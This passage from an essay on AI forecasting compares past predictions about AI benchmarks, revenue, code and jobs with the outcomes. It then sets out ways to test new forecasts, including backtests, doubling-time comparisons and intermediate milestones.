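| Code and jobs | | | 90% of code in six months; half of office jobs |
| Revenue | Survey median; Cotra; *AI 2027*, slightly | | |

Progress beat the old time-horizon trend, but people who adjusted for the recent acceleration were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. "Benchmarks beat forecasts" therefore describes unadjusted trend lines better than forecasters. Revenue contradicts the other half of the summary, that economic effects fell short of forecasts, because it exceeded even optimistic ones. The claims about code and jobs fit the summary best. They ran late, possibly because each depended on companies adopting AI and reorganising their work as well as on better models.

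The claims about jobs are also the most subject to selection bias. Taylor found that most of the predictions she scored overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from it. Sceptics receive less attention when they are right. For example, Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a fixed list by the end of 2025.

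One browser is too small a sample to support any pattern for finished products. The benchmark results aren't independent, since the first reasoning models improved many scores at once. OpenAI announced o3 shortly after the survey opened, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022, three years earlier than he forecast, and the rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not appear. The review also introduced Kokotajlo's next scenario to readers, which was a reason to present his record favorably.

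### Testing a new forecast

Given these errors, forecasters can check a new forecast in several ways, starting with a backtest like the one Malo and colleagues ran. They can measure each miss in doublings, as log2(actual/predicted), and multiply by the doubling time to convert it into months. A good backtest also compares several slopes, because the last model measured can change which slope looks right.

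Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 forecast allows such a comparison. They had evidence for doubling times of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months, and settled on 4.5 months with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. The table applies these doubling times to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025.

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon a year later |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.3 hours |
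| 4.5 months | 6.3 hours |
| 3.5 months | 10.8 hours |
| 2.5 months | 28 hours |

The forecast's interval contains both Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and GPT-5.4's 5.7 hours a month later, so the forecast did as well as anyone could have expected when it was made.

A statistical interval around one slope doesn't include the uncertainty about which slope to use. On the trend since 2023, Malo and colleagues project that models will complete month-long tasks half the time by September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. On the trend since 2019, the date is November 2028, well outside that interval. Requiring 80% success moves the range to between September 2028 and August 2030. On Second Thoughts, Newman compared two doubling times for 100-person-year projects. A doubling time of four months gave the early 2030s, and seven months gave about 2035. He added a few years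 for the step from 50% success to full competence.

Forecasters should also write down in advance what would count as success. Taylor records a prediction by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026". By METR's data, this came true at 50% reliability when Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. At 80% reliability, even the model with the 17.4-hour horizon managed only 3.1 hours. If the prediction was about how long an agent keeps running, the 19-day MirrorCode run easily meets it.

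In a 2026 survey of 13,338 developers who build software in-house, 18.6% said they were replacing paid vendors. Malo and colleagues propose checking by 2028 whether the share has risen above that figure. But chance alone could move it by more than half a percentage point, and the respondents chose to take part. The test would be stronger if it required a share of, say, 25%.

Distant forecasts also need intermediate predictions, so that readers can start checking them long before the final date. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research credited the company for making a prediction but wanted a more precise one with milestones. It wrote its own definition of powerful AI and put the probability of reaching it by then at about 6%.

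A forecast about software should cover the working system as well as the benchmark score. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method estimates when models will master a benchmark, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland added three months of progress, at the 2024 pace, for handling codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and six more for working from a vague description without tests. Two professional forecasters added 11 months for the first step and 18 for the second. The totals, 9 and 29 months, differ so much because there was little data, but a forecast based on the score alone would have added no time for either step.

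Cotra's list for 2026 includes forecasts about finished products that other people could try. She gave about an 80% chance that, from a one-paragraph prompt, AI could make a simple, two-hour illustrated story game as good as the worst ones that at least dozens of people buy. She gave similar odds against AI making a ten-hour text game as good as a named classic. The list has ten such predictions, five that AI will succeed and five that it won't, so she expects about eight to be right. Ten are too few to test her judgement because, if the predictions were independent, someone who was right only 60% of the time would get eight or more correct about one time in six.
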